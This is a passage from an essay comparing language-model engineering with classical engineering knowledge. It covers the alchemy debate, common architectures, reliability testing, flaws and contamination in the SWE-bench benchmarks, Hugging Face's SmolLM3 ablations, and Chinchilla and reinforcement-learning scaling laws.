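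The neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, replied the next day in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He called the comparison insulting and, more importantly, wrong, because engineers had built telescopes before there was a theory of optics, steam engines before thermodynamics, and aeroplanes before the aerodynamics of flight. He also thought the criticism dangerous. By his account, researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years because nobody could prove that training would succeed, although it worked in practice. He compared using only the methods one has a theory for to searching for lost car keys under the street light when one dropped them somewhere else.

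The two sides were closer than the word "insulting" suggests. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Rahimi and Recht explained that they meant alchemy as a method that produces practical results, not as an insult. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi said the problem was more about teaching than theory. He asked for simple experiments and simple theorems, and suggested that LeCun was good at building networks because he had run more experiments than almost anyone. In Polanyi's terms, Rahimi was complaining that too much of the field's knowledge was tacit. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) made a more hopeful comparison, to cryptography before Claude Shannon and before Diffie and Hellman, since cryptographers did eventually get a theory.

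LeCun's history is good, but it only partly supports him. James Watt had no thermodynamics, yet he knew how his engine worked. Steam pushed the piston, and a separate vessel condensed the steam so that the cylinder could stay hot. He knew the operational principle but not the science behind it. Engineers are in the same position with gradient descent. They understand trained models less well, because they also lack the operational principle.

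VentureBeat later reported that Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI had called deep learning alchemy, and that LeCun still disagreed. In 2026 Simon and colleagues wrote that training and using large models "remains more alchemy than science". But they also argue that a theory they call learning mechanics is on its way. Their evidence includes simplified networks whose training mathematicians can solve exactly, regularities that hold across many networks, and rules for carrying settings from small networks to large ones. These rules already save money, since engineers can tune the learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a large one.

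Sceptics reply that theorists have tried for decades, and that the networks they understand are primitive next to a language model. Simon and colleagues concede that extending the theory to language models will take a lot of work. But they argue that theorists can develop useful theories of single components before they have a theory of the whole, and that researchers now have far more phenomena to study. They expect theorists to solve their ten main open problems within a decade.

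Even if they are right, the theory would not supply what is missing from the trained model. It would describe averages, such as a network's overall error, and they say it would be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own. Similarly, thermodynamics set limits on what every engine could do but did not explain what a particular valve was for.

### "Grown, not built"

Some AI developers say that their systems are grown, not built. The newsletter essay *Tracing Thought in Language Models* describes language models as trained rather than designed. It also quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in April 2025 that developers' lack of understanding of their own AI systems is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Lindsey and colleagues make a related comparison with living organisms, whose intricate mechanisms arose through the simple process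 of evolution.

It is too strong to call this lack of understanding unprecedented. Farmers bred animals for thousands of years without genetics, and doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain. But the claim may hold for engineering in the narrower sense of assembling machines for a purpose, which includes neither breeding cows nor making aspirin.

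The slogan also hides how much people decide, from the architecture to the human feedback, and how much they can measure. Engineers can read every internal number of a model, which no farmer can do with a crop. Campolo and Crawford objected when experts earlier described deep learning as magic, arguing that such language shields the creators of these systems from accountability. The same worry applies to "grown" if a company uses the word to explain away a harmful product. The slogan describes the trained model fairly, but it is misleading about the training procedure and the architecture.

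### A standard layout

Engineers of language models do much better on the other half of Vincenti's first category, the normal configuration. The evidence comes mainly from companies that publish their models. DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) and four models of 2025, namely Meta's Llama 4, Alibaba's Qwen3, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, have the following in common, at least in their larger versions:

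- Attention layers and MLP layers take turns, and both read from and add to a residual stream.
- A normalisation step rescales the numbers before each layer.
- The attention layers encode the order of the tokens by rotating lists of numbers, a method known as rotary position embedding.
- The MLP layers contain gates, which let one set of numbers control how much of another passes through.
- Many MLP blocks, called experts, sit side by side, and a small network picks a few of them for each token while the rest stay idle.

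Kimi K2 largely uses DeepSeek-V3's layout, with more experts and fewer attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer. The models differ mostly in how they reduce the computation that attention requires. In some, groups of heads share part of their calculation, while DeepSeek compresses it and gpt-oss limits some layers to nearby tokens. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next went further and replaced three in every four attention layers with a kind that needs less computation. The Chinese company MiniMax had also used attention that needed less computation in its M1 model, but it returned to the full version in M2. Outsiders know less about the closed models that lead the field in 2026, but Gurnee and colleagues described the transformer that year as the architecture on which large language models are based.

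This is a normal configuration, but the engineers agree on it without having a full operational principle for it. They therefore can't say in advance which features are essential and which are habit, and they find out by trying, as MiniMax did.

The convergence is relevant to Michael Jackson's complaint that software engineers lack normal designs because they don't specialise. Jackson (2005), in *Problem frames and software engineering*, concluded that only normal design can realistically be expected to produce a reliable product without major defects. In *Engineering and Software Engineering*, he explained that compilers and file systems were exceptions because their builders are often their users, so they know what is wanted, and because the builders don't have to deal with the messy physical world.

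Builders of language models now look like specialists in Jackson's sense. A large community has worked on one kind of artefact for years, has standard names for its parts, and publishes many examples for others to study. Its members also use their own product heavily, at least for writing code. Yet specialisation has brought only some of the benefits Jackson expected, and his example of the Therac-25 suggests why. Software defects in this radiotherapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. The investigators could name the hardware parts, such as the turntable and the mirror, but the software parts had no standard names. They could recommend better documentation and testing, but they could not tie a specific lesson to a standard software design, because there was none. Very similar accidents happened more than twenty years later.

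A trained model has the same difficulty at its most important level. Engineers have names for attention heads and MLP blocks, but none for the part or arrangement that determines whether the model refuses a dangerous request. When a model answers such a request, they usually add training examples or a filter. Features may one day provide the missing vocabulary, though Lindsey and colleagues say that the notion of a feature is still fuzzy. Models also lack specialisation by use. A pendulum clock is used in a restricted setting, whereas a company sells one general-purpose model to lawyers, programmers and lonely people, and its engineers cannot study all of these settings in detail.

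### Testing without understanding

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby 2024) explains why specialists in critical systems don't accept passing tests as a substitute for knowing how a system works. Commercial aircraft are allowed no more than about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. If a system has run for *n* hours without failing, and we know nothing else about it, it has only about a 50–50 chance of running for another *n* hours without failing. Showing a rate of one in a billion by testing alone would therefore take about a billion hours, or 115,000 years. With a thousand copies running at once, it would still take more than a century.

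The 50–50 figure follows from a short calculation. Suppose that every possible failure rate seemed equally likely at the start. After *n* hours without a failure, the chance of a further *m* hours without one is

n / (n + m)

which is one half when *m* equals *n*. After 10,000 hours of testing, the chance of lasting another 100,000 hours is about 9 per cent.

Engineers who understand a system can predict a longer period without failure from the same amount of testing. They examine how a critical system works, what could go wrong and how the design prevents it, until they are, say, 95 per cent confident that it contains no faults. Bloomfield and Rushby report that after *n* hours without a failure, such engineers can expect another 10*n* failure-free hours. The 10,000 hours of testing then support 100,000 hours of service, which might cover the first year of a small fleet. Experience from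 that year then supports a prediction for the next.

Bloomfield and Rushby think such understanding is infeasible for machine learning at present. They recommend trusting the learned component as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler systems that can catch its errors. This works only where a simple system can recognise an error. A system that guards a self-driving car has to detect other vehicles, which itself takes machine learning.

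Many uses of AI need far less reliability than aircraft do, and testing alone may be enough to establish a failure rate of one in a thousand. But the tests must be a fair sample of the conditions of use, and nobody has a list of those conditions for a general-purpose model. Widespread use can supply operating hours much faster than any test programme. A million conversations running at once add up to a billion hours in six weeks. But these hours come after release, when failures already affect people, and they are evidence of future reliability only as long as the system and its conditions of use stay much the same.

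Replacing a model with a newly trained one changes the system, because the parameters differ even if the layout is the same. Engineers could apply their experience with the old model to the new one with some confidence if they knew that separately trained models work the same way inside. Simon and colleagues review evidence that networks represent data in increasingly similar ways as they grow larger and more capable, but they add that in recent work the apparent convergence depended heavily on how researchers measured similarity.

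## Criteria, theory, data and rules of thumb in machine learning

Propeller designers managed for years without an adequate theory of the blade, because they knew what they wanted from a propeller and had good measurements of many shapes. Engineers who cannot explain a trained model might get by in the same way. They would need to be strong in Vincenti's other five categories, but they are strong in only some. They know a good deal about how to train a model but much less about how to tell whether it is good.

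### What counts as a good model

Practitioners mostly express their criteria as benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and it turns a vague quality such as "good at programming" into a number. SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its problems from real bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a report and the code from before the bug was fixed, and has to repair it. It succeeds if the repaired code passes a set of tests that the model has not seen. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these problems, with three engineers reviewing each one, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Companies quoted their scores on this smaller set when they released new models.

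*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why OpenAI stopped reporting scores on that benchmark in February 2026. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the test were responsible. It picked the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). In 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. For example, one set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem never mentioned. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for things that the problem description did not include. One problem described a single bug, but its tests covered three.

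The 59.4 per cent figure applies only to problems that o3 found hard. The 82 faulty problems make up about 16 per cent of the whole set, so a model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score about 84 per cent, which is close to what the best models were already scoring.

Some models had also seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one of these required a parameter named `edit_only`, which a solver would have had to guess, but GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI then tested a model from each of three companies, and all three could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could do this from a problem's identification number alone. OpenAI had mixed interests in this audit, because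 faulty tests lower its models' scores and memorised answers raise them, but it reported both.

OpenAI recommended replacing the old benchmark with a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro. The best pass rate on its 731 public problems rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30 per cent of the problems were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

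For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. They assessed construct validity, the degree to which a score supports claims about the quality that the test is meant to measure. Among the articles that defined this quality, 47.8 per cent used a contested definition, and tests of "harmlessness" and similar qualities were prominent examples. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

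They also give an example of a sensible-looking choice that can mislead. Some benchmarks reuse questions from AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Such questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score does not predict how it will do with larger numbers.

The review covers articles up to 2024, so it misses the newest benchmarks, and when two reviewers judged the same article they agreed only moderately. It assessed how the makers of each benchmark designed and justified it, and a poorly justified benchmark can still be a good test.

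Researchers can check validity from the scores themselves. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) borrows the method from psychology. Suppose each score follows a simple formula:

score = λ × ability + error

where λ measures how strongly the test reflects the ability. If two mathematics tests each correlate at 0.9 with mathematical ability and their errors are unrelated, the two sets of scores should correlate at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. They should also correlate more strongly with each other than with tests of something else, such as translation. If they do not, the tests may be measuring general competence, or familiarity with exam questions.

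Aeronautical engineers had a more direct check, because they could compare their measurements with pilots' opinions of the same aircraft. Machine learning engineers have plenty of measurements but often skip this comparison. Only 31.2 per cent of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting. The limits on stick force also stayed useful for as long as aircraft kept the same general shape, because aircraft are not trained on their flight tests. A public benchmark can lose its value within a couple of years because models improve and its answers end up in their training data.

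Engineers of safety-critical systems start from requirements. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes how they list the possible harms, settle with regulators and the public how much risk is tolerable, and give each subsystem its own target. Many industries grade these targets from level 1, which traffic lights might need, to level 4, which an airliner's electronic controls need. The engineers then test whether each part and the whole system meet their targets in a defined operating environment.

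A benchmark score comes with no such target. A bank cannot tell from a score of 80 per cent on SWE-bench Verified whether it can let the model change its payment software. Engineers also cannot divide the allowed risk among a model's parts when they do not know what the parts do. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents about how their models should behave, which state the goals more fully than a benchmark can. But words such as "helpful" and "honest" are at about the stage that "stable" and "responsive" had reached for aircraft before anyone measured the force on the control stick.

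### Theory before and after the experiment

Practitioners have some exact theory, and most of it is accounting. While a language model writes, it stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for each earlier token in each attention head, so that it does not have to calculate them again. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a detailed account by a company that releases open models, gives the memory this takes:

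M = 2 × b × s × l × h × d

Here *b* is the number of bytes per number, *s* the number of tokens, *l* the number of layers, *h* the number of heads in each layer and *d* the length of each list. For a model with the dimensions of Meta's Llama 3 70B and a text of 8,192 tokens, the formula gives about 20 gigabytes if every head keeps its own lists, and about five if groups of four heads share them. An engineer can calculate this before training anything, but cannot tell from the formula whether sharing will make the model worse.

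The cost of training follows a similar rule:

C ≈ 6ND

where *C* is the number of arithmetic operations, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens in training. SmolLM3, the model whose development the playbook describes, has 3 billion parameters and trained on 11 trillion tokens, so it needed about 2 × 10²³ operations. Like control-volume analysis, these formulas work without any account of what happens inside.

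Theory also supplies starting values. Training estimates the direction of each step from a batch of examples, and the random error in that estimate has a variance of σ²/B, where *B* is the size of the batch. The learning rate η multiplies the step, so the variance of the step is

η²σ²/B

An engineer who makes the batch four times as large can therefore double the learning rate and keep the same amount of randomness. The playbook calls this a useful rule of thumb, because the details of common optimisers such as AdamW, a variant of Adam, can make it inaccurate. It suggests branching the training run for a short time, with one copy at the old settings and the other at the new ones, and switching only if the two loss curves agree. Stacey and colleagues list "phenomenological theories with ad hoc assumptions" among Vincenti's theoretical tools, and the rule would fit well in that category.

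Engineers rely on fitted curves to find the best learning rate for a given amount of training compute. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried many combinations of learning rate and batch size at several amounts of compute, kept those within a small margin of the best result, and fitted a line to them on a logarithmic plot. The playbook's example of such a series of experiments runs from 10¹⁷ to 2 × 10¹⁹ operations. SmolLM3's training run was about ten thousand times larger than the top of that range, and Hugging Face chose the model's learning rate by trial.

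Explanations for a design decision often come after it or play no part in it. Engineers usually pack several short documents into one training sequence, which lets the model draw on one document, such as a recipe, while it processes an unrelated one, such as a computer program. Some researchers found that models learn better when engineers block this. According to the playbook, Zhao and colleagues attributed the gain to removing irrelevant text, and Zhu and colleagues attributed it to the model handling shorter stretches of text. Hugging Face found almost no difference in its own small test but blocked access between documents anyway because doing so speeds up training on long sequences, so its decision did not depend on which explanation was right.

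### A training report as a propeller test

Machine learning engineers get most of their numbers from ablations and sweeps. An ablation repeats a training run with one thing removed or changed. A sweep tries a series of values for one setting. Both are the kind of parameter variation that Durand and Lesley used on propellers.

Hugging Face ran more than 100 ablations for SmolLM3. It wanted a model that could run on a phone and handle several languages and very long texts. Its standard trial model had about a billion parameters and the same layout as one of Meta's Llama models. Training it on 45 billion tokens took eight processors about a day and a half. The engineers changed one thing at a time. If a change altered the number of parameters, they adjusted the number of layers to keep the size about the same. They tried some settings directly on models of the final size.

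| What the engineers varied | What they found | What they chose for SmolLM3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How many sets of keys and values 32 attention heads share: 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 | 1 and 2 were clearly worse; 4, 8 and 16 roughly matched 32 | Sharing within groups of heads |
| One table for converting tokens to numbers and back, or two | One table in a 1.2-billion-parameter model matched two in a 1.46-billion one on all benchmarks except one | One table |
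| Position encoding in every layer, or in three layers out of four | No real difference on short texts | Three out of four, to help with long texts |
| Learning rate, including 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.0003 | 0.0002 was much faster than 0.0001; 0.0003 was only slightly better | 0.0002, because 0.0003 carried more risk of instability |
| Optimiser: AdamW, AdEMAMix or Muon | AdamW was the most stable in the small model but ended with a higher loss than the other two | AdamW, after the other two diverged more often at 3 billion parameters |
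| Batch size, from 2 to 4 million tokens | Hardly any effect | 2.36 million, which processed text fastest |

Several of these experiments found no difference, which is useful because the engineer can then choose on other grounds, such as speed or memory. The company also found that the learning rate does not have to be exact. In the small trial model, rates of 0.0005 and 0.005 gave comparable results, while 0.05 made the loss shoot up almost immediately.

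The optimiser experiment shows how a result can fail to carry over from a small model to a large one. Muon beat AdamW at one billion parameters when the engineers tuned it well, but at three billion it diverged more often. The engineers later found a bug in the code that spreads training over many processors. They suspect it caused the divergence but have not confirmed this, so they cannot say whether Muon is unsuitable at that size. Hugging Face did some checks at full size, as Durand and Lesley had done with their propellers, and *SmolLM3* reports that grouped attention matched the full version in a three-billion-parameter model too. The playbook's rule is to discard a change that hurts a small model, but to test again before trusting one that helps.

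The measurements are also fairly noisy. To save time, the engineers scored most trial models on only 1,000 questions from each benchmark. If a model gets half of them right, the standard error is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1000) ≈ 1.6 percentage points

so a gap of one point between two models may mean nothing. Answering the same questions reduces this uncertainty somewhat, but each training run adds some randomness of its own. The training loss is more precise, but it can mislead. A model trained on Wikipedia reaches a lower loss than one trained on web pages, because the next word in Wikipedia is easier to predict, and yet it may be no more capable.

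An ablation is harder to reuse than a propeller chart because it shows only which of two settings worked better for one kind of model, one mix of data and one length of training. The playbook warns that settings in published reports are the best values for another team's combination, and that some may have been chosen early in a project and never rechecked. The next team can start from those values but should run its own tests around them. Hugging Face used 115,200 processor-hours for ablations, about 42 per cent of the number used for the final training run, and published the configuration files so that others can repeat the runs. Many leading companies keep such results secret, so some of the field's best data may be unavailable to most of its engineers.

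### What the workshop can make

Practical considerations decided several features of SmolLM3, much as aircraft designers had to take the rivet gun into account. Hugging Face did not test the compressed attention that DeepSeek uses, because its training software did not yet support it. It ruled out a model with many experts partly for the same reason, and partly because a phone would have to hold all the experts in memory. A penalty that keeps the model's output scores from growing too large did no harm in the trials, but the engineers left it out because their version slowed down training.

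Many rules of thumb concern data. Adding scientific papers from arXiv, a large online archive, can make small models worse, even though the papers seem like excellent training material. According to the playbook, they are too specialised and narrow in style. Most developers split numbers into single digits so that a model does not have to learn separately how each long number behaves in addition. The playbook also reports that better data usually brings the largest gains, although engineers are drawn to questions of architecture.

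Other rules deal with instability, which appears as sudden jumps in the loss and is more common in large runs. Engineers limit it by adding normalisation, penalising large numbers, or exempting some parameters from weight decay, a procedure that gradually shrinks parameters. Normalising the numbers inside attention makes training steadier, but another team found that it harms performance on long texts, so Hugging Face did not use it.

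Some rules may be just habit. Llama 1, 2 and 3 and three generations of DeepSeek models all used the same three optimiser settings. Most developers also raise the learning rate gradually at the start of training over a fixed number of steps, often 2,000, regardless of model size. Each practice could be close to optimal, or it could persist because testing an alternative at full size costs too much.

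Engineers also gain some of this knowledge from failures. Hugging Face restarted its main training run after a trillion tokens because of an unexpected problem at scale, and lost 46,080 processor-hours to the restart and some debugging. The billion-parameter trials did not need to split the model itself across processors, so they could not have revealed a fault in the code that does the splitting. The company now advises engineers to test every change, however small, including software library upgrades. The budget for the main run, which used 384 processors for 30 days, also had to allow for occasional downtime.

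The playbook is an attempt to write down practical knowledge of this sort. According to the playbook, published research leaves out the "2 a.m. dataloader debugging sessions", meaning nights spent fixing the code that feeds text to the processors. But it is an unusually open report from a company that trains fairly small models. Engineers who run far larger training jobs probably have practical knowledge they have never published.

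### Choosing the next experiment

Engineers can't test everything, so they need judgement about which experiments are worth running. Suppose a team is considering ten changes to a model and can adopt or reject each, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. One trial run in Hugging Face's standard setup takes about 288 processor-hours, so trying every combination would take about 295,000, more than the 276,480 of the final run. Testing the ten changes one at a time takes about 3,000, but it can miss changes that help only in combination.

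The playbook therefore offers a procedure:

1. Start from a published model that works and is close to the size you want.
2. Consider only changes that serve the model's intended use or make training more efficient.
3. Test the best-established changes first, one at a time.
4. Add each change that works to the baseline, and test the next one against the result.
5. Set a deadline, then stop experimenting and train the model.

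This is a method in Stacey and colleagues' sense, and it is normal design almost by definition. According to the playbook, starting from a proven layout spares a team from rediscovering problems that other people have spent years correcting. The procedure does not help anyone who lacks a proven layout.

The playbook also leaves a lot to judgement, such as which changes look promising and when a small gain justifies a risk. Following a method rigidly is easier than knowing when to depart from it. Stacey and colleagues cite reports from Danish engineering companies that only experienced managers seemed to dare to use the flexibility their methods allowed. To gain such experience, the playbook recommends training often. It says that a team that trains a model every quarter will improve much faster than one that trains a model every year.

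AI agents now do some of this work, for example in OpenAI's benchmark audits. To find out what other models had memorised, OpenAI gave GPT-5 up to 15 turns with each model on each problem. GPT-5 could change its questions based on earlier answers, as a human experimenter would. Another model graded the results, and people checked the examples that OpenAI published.

OpenAI compared agents with people in its audit of SWE-Bench Pro. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious problems. Agents then read the code and ran the tests, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 problems to be broken. Five experienced engineers also examined each of the 286, and the company counted 249 as broken. The largest disagreement was about tests so lax that an incomplete repair could pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of all the problems in the benchmark, compared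 with 4.1 per cent in the agents' review. Lax tests make models look better than they are, and an audit by agents alone would have missed more of them. The figures come from OpenAI, which was assessing its own product.

Even so, OpenAI says that checks on this scale used to be too expensive or impractical. Agents save people's time, so it is now worth running checks that nobody would have spent a week on. But they do not make training runs cheaper, so someone still has to choose which of the 1,024 combinations to try. If agents do more of the choosing, a team may train more models but learn less from each, because the people who decide what to build will have watched fewer runs go wrong.

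### The five categories side by side

| Category | What practitioners possess | How good it is | Dated example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Criteria and specifications | Many benchmarks, and written descriptions of how a model should behave | Weak. Many aims are vague, tests contain errors, and models may have seen the answers | February 2026: OpenAI reports serious faults in 59.4 per cent of 138 hard problems in SWE-bench Verified |
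| Theoretical tools | Exact formulas for memory and cost, approximate rules for settings, fitted curves | Strong on resources, weak on what a model will be able to do | October 2025: Hugging Face publishes a memory formula that engineers can use before any training |
| Quantitative data | Results of ablations and sweeps | Plentiful, but noisy and tied to one kind of model and data | October 2025: Hugging Face reports more than 100 ablations for one model |
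| Practical considerations | Rules about data, instability, software and hardware | Useful but partly habit, and often unpublished | October 2025: Hugging Face describes restarting a run after a trillion tokens |
| Design instrumentalities | Written methods, and judgement about what to test | Methods are good where a proven layout exists; judgement is hard to check | 2026: agents' review of SWE-Bench Pro finds 200 broken problems and engineers find 249, by OpenAI's count |

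## The same design at a larger scale

The smallest departure from a proven design is to change only its scale. Developers who enlarge a language model this way want to know the result beforehand, because a large training run costs too much to repeat. Propeller designers had a similar problem and a better solution.

### Why a small propeller can stand in for a large one

Designers could apply Durand and Lesley's wind-tunnel results to much larger propellers because of dimensional analysis, a method that starts from a list of everything the result might depend on. For thrust, lecture notes from MIT list the propeller's diameter *D*, its rate of rotation *n* and the flight speed *V*, along with the density, viscosity and compressibility of the air. Thrust cannot depend on whether somebody measures in feet or in metres, so engineers can rewrite the relationship in pure numbers, which have no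 units. Density times *n*² times *D*⁴ has the units of a force. Thrust divided by it is therefore a pure number, the thrust coefficient:

C_T = T / (ρn²D⁴)

Another pure number is the advance ratio:

J = V / (nD)

The advance ratio *J* is the number of diameters the propeller moves forward in one turn, and it determines the angle at which the air meets the blades. Two propellers of the same shape at the same *J* have the same thrust coefficient if viscosity and compressibility have little effect.

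A one-metre model propeller that turns 30 times a second in a wind of 24 metres per second has a *J* of 0.8. A three-metre propeller that turns 20 times a second has the same *J* at 48 metres per second, and its thrust is (20/30)² × 3⁴ = 36 times as large. If the model pulls with 100 newtons, the big propeller will pull with about 3,600, and an engineer can calculate this before anyone builds it.

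Viscosity and compressibility each add a pure number. The Reynolds number compares the momentum of the air with its viscosity, and the Mach number compares the speed of the blade with the speed of sound. A scale model in ordinary air cannot match both, because a model one third of the size would have to turn nine times as fast to match the Reynolds number and three times as fast to match the Mach number. Engineers usually match *J* and accept some error. Deters, Ananda and Selig (2014) measured how large this error can get in 31 small propellers, between 2.25 and 9 inches across. Performance improved as the Reynolds number rose, and some propellers gained around 10 per cent in efficiency. Water can turn to vapour where the pressure drops around a ship's propeller, so the course notes of MIT OpenCourseWare (2006) add a number for pressure.

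Before building anything, an engineer who uses this method has a list of what could spoil the prediction, but the list includes only variables that somebody thought of. Builders in earlier centuries kept the shape of a successful structure and enlarged it in proportion. An article published by the American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC, 2006) recalls Galileo's stories of large ships and obelisks that broke up spontaneously as a result. When an object is enlarged in proportion, its weight grows with the cube of its length, while the area of the cross-section that carries the weight grows with the square, so the stress in an obelisk ten times as long in every direction is ten times as high.

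### A fitted law for language models

Developers have no such list for language models. Instead, they train many small models, plot the results and fit a curve to them. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 transformers with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted this formula to the loss:

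L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* now stands for the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since no predictor can always guess the next word. The other two terms are the loss added by the network's finite size and by the finite amount of training. The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

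The team's best-known model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For a model of that size, the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 0.0835 + 0.1632 ≈ 1.937

Training a model with ten times as many parameters on ten times as much text takes about a hundred times as much computing. This shrinks the last two terms to 0.0382 and 0.0856, and the loss falls to about 1.814. The probability that the model typically gives to the right next token, e^(−L), rises from 14.4 to 16.3 per cent.

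These constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, did not have the original data, so they recovered it from a published figure. They read each model's size and training compute from the position of its dot, and its loss from the dot's colour. They then fitted the same formula to 240 of the dots.

| Constants | Loss, 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens | Loss, ten times as much of both | Improvement |
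| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 1.937 | 1.814 | 0.123 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.974 | 1.886 | 0.088 |

The correction reduces the gain from the larger run by more than a quarter. Besiroglu and colleagues became suspicious partly because the original error margins were so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 training runs. The original team had averaged the errors over all runs instead of summing them, which made the fitting program stop before it found the best values. One of the team's lead authors confirmed this. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 added a further error of about 13 per cent in the data term at 100 billion tokens.

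A developer using the faulty constants would conclude that a model needs about 70 training tokens per parameter, when the corrected figure is about 20. Chinchilla itself was not affected, because two other methods in the same paper also gave about 20. Other researchers used the faulty fit, though. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) contrasts a best size of 40 billion parameters on one dataset with 73 billion on another, for the same amount of computing. The smaller figure came from the faulty fit and the larger from another method, so the difference in data probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

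Researchers have since checked the correction. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) arrives at almost the same constants, but finds that more flexible curves fit the data better than the formula does. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) supports the advice to increase parameters and text at about the same rate.

Both worked examples are outside the tested range. According to *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), the recovered runs stop at 16.2 billion parameters and 318 billion tokens, so Chinchilla is more than four times beyond the range and the larger model more than forty times. *Skaling* (2026) found that, in one collection of training runs, the standard formula's error was about three times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it. A new formula with a different shape cut the error nearly in half inside the range but was hardly any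 better far outside it.

Extrapolation has also worked for a large training run. Hoffmann and colleagues looked for the best model size for a given computing budget, using runs of up to about 3 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They then trained Chinchilla with about 190 times as many operations, the same budget as an earlier DeepMind model, Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and more than four times as much training text, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

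Still, the loss formula has less theory behind it than the thrust coefficient. Two propellers at the same *J* behave alike because of the physics of air, and an engineer can look up which conditions have to hold. Nobody has derived 0.35 from the way a transformer works. Hoffmann and colleagues gave theoretical reasons for splitting the loss into three terms, but theory for simpler cases suggested exponents of about one half, and the data gave lower ones. The numbers also depend on the model's design. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fits the same formula to language models that fill in a whole passage in stages instead of writing one token after another. For the same budget, the best model of this kind is smaller and needs 2.2 to 6.7 times as much text, which a developer could not have worked out from the older constants.

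### Carrying the settings over

Developers also have to choose the settings for a large run, and the best learning rate for a small network is often too high for a wide one. Each unit adds up contributions from all the units in the layer before it. If there are *n* of them and one training step moves every weight by η in the direction that raises the sum, the sum changes by about *nη*. Doubling the width of that layer doubles the change, and training may become unstable. Developers can prevent this by making the step for these weights proportional to 1/*n*. Greg Yang and colleagues published a full set of such rules in 2021, covering the starting values as well as the step sizes.

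Rules of this kind are closer to the propeller laws than the loss formula is, because anybody can check the reasoning against the arithmetic of the network. But the argument about width doesn't cover the longer training, different data and additional processors that a large run usually involves. For these, developers depend on formulas fitted to experimental results. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that the best model size, batch size and learning rate for game-playing agents follow power laws in the amount of computing used. The researchers used these laws to choose the settings for a run of 10¹⁹ operations, which set a record on the game benchmark Craftax.

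A training setting that does not carry over to other scales can distort a scaling law unnoticed. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted an earlier law, from which developers concluded that with ten times the compute they should train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, Kaplan's team had lowered the learning rate on a schedule designed for 130 billion tokens, whatever the length of the run. Models that stopped earlier had not finished the schedule, so they performed worse than they should have, and extra text looked less useful than it was. Developers followed the law's advice for some time. GPT-3, Jurassic-1 and Gopher each had at least 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens. All three were large transformers of normal design, but their developers had used too much of their compute on model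 size and too little on text.

### Scaling laws for reinforcement learning

Developers now spend much of their computing on reinforcement learning after the model has learned from text. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 processor-hours looking for a law for this stage. They measured the share of held-out mathematics problems that a model solved, and fitted an S-shaped curve:

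R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

*R*₀ is the success rate at the start, *A* the ceiling, *C* the computing used and *B* the steepness of the curve. When *C* reaches *C*_mid, the model has made half of its possible gain. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 processor-hours and used it to predict the next 50,000. The measured results followed the prediction closely.

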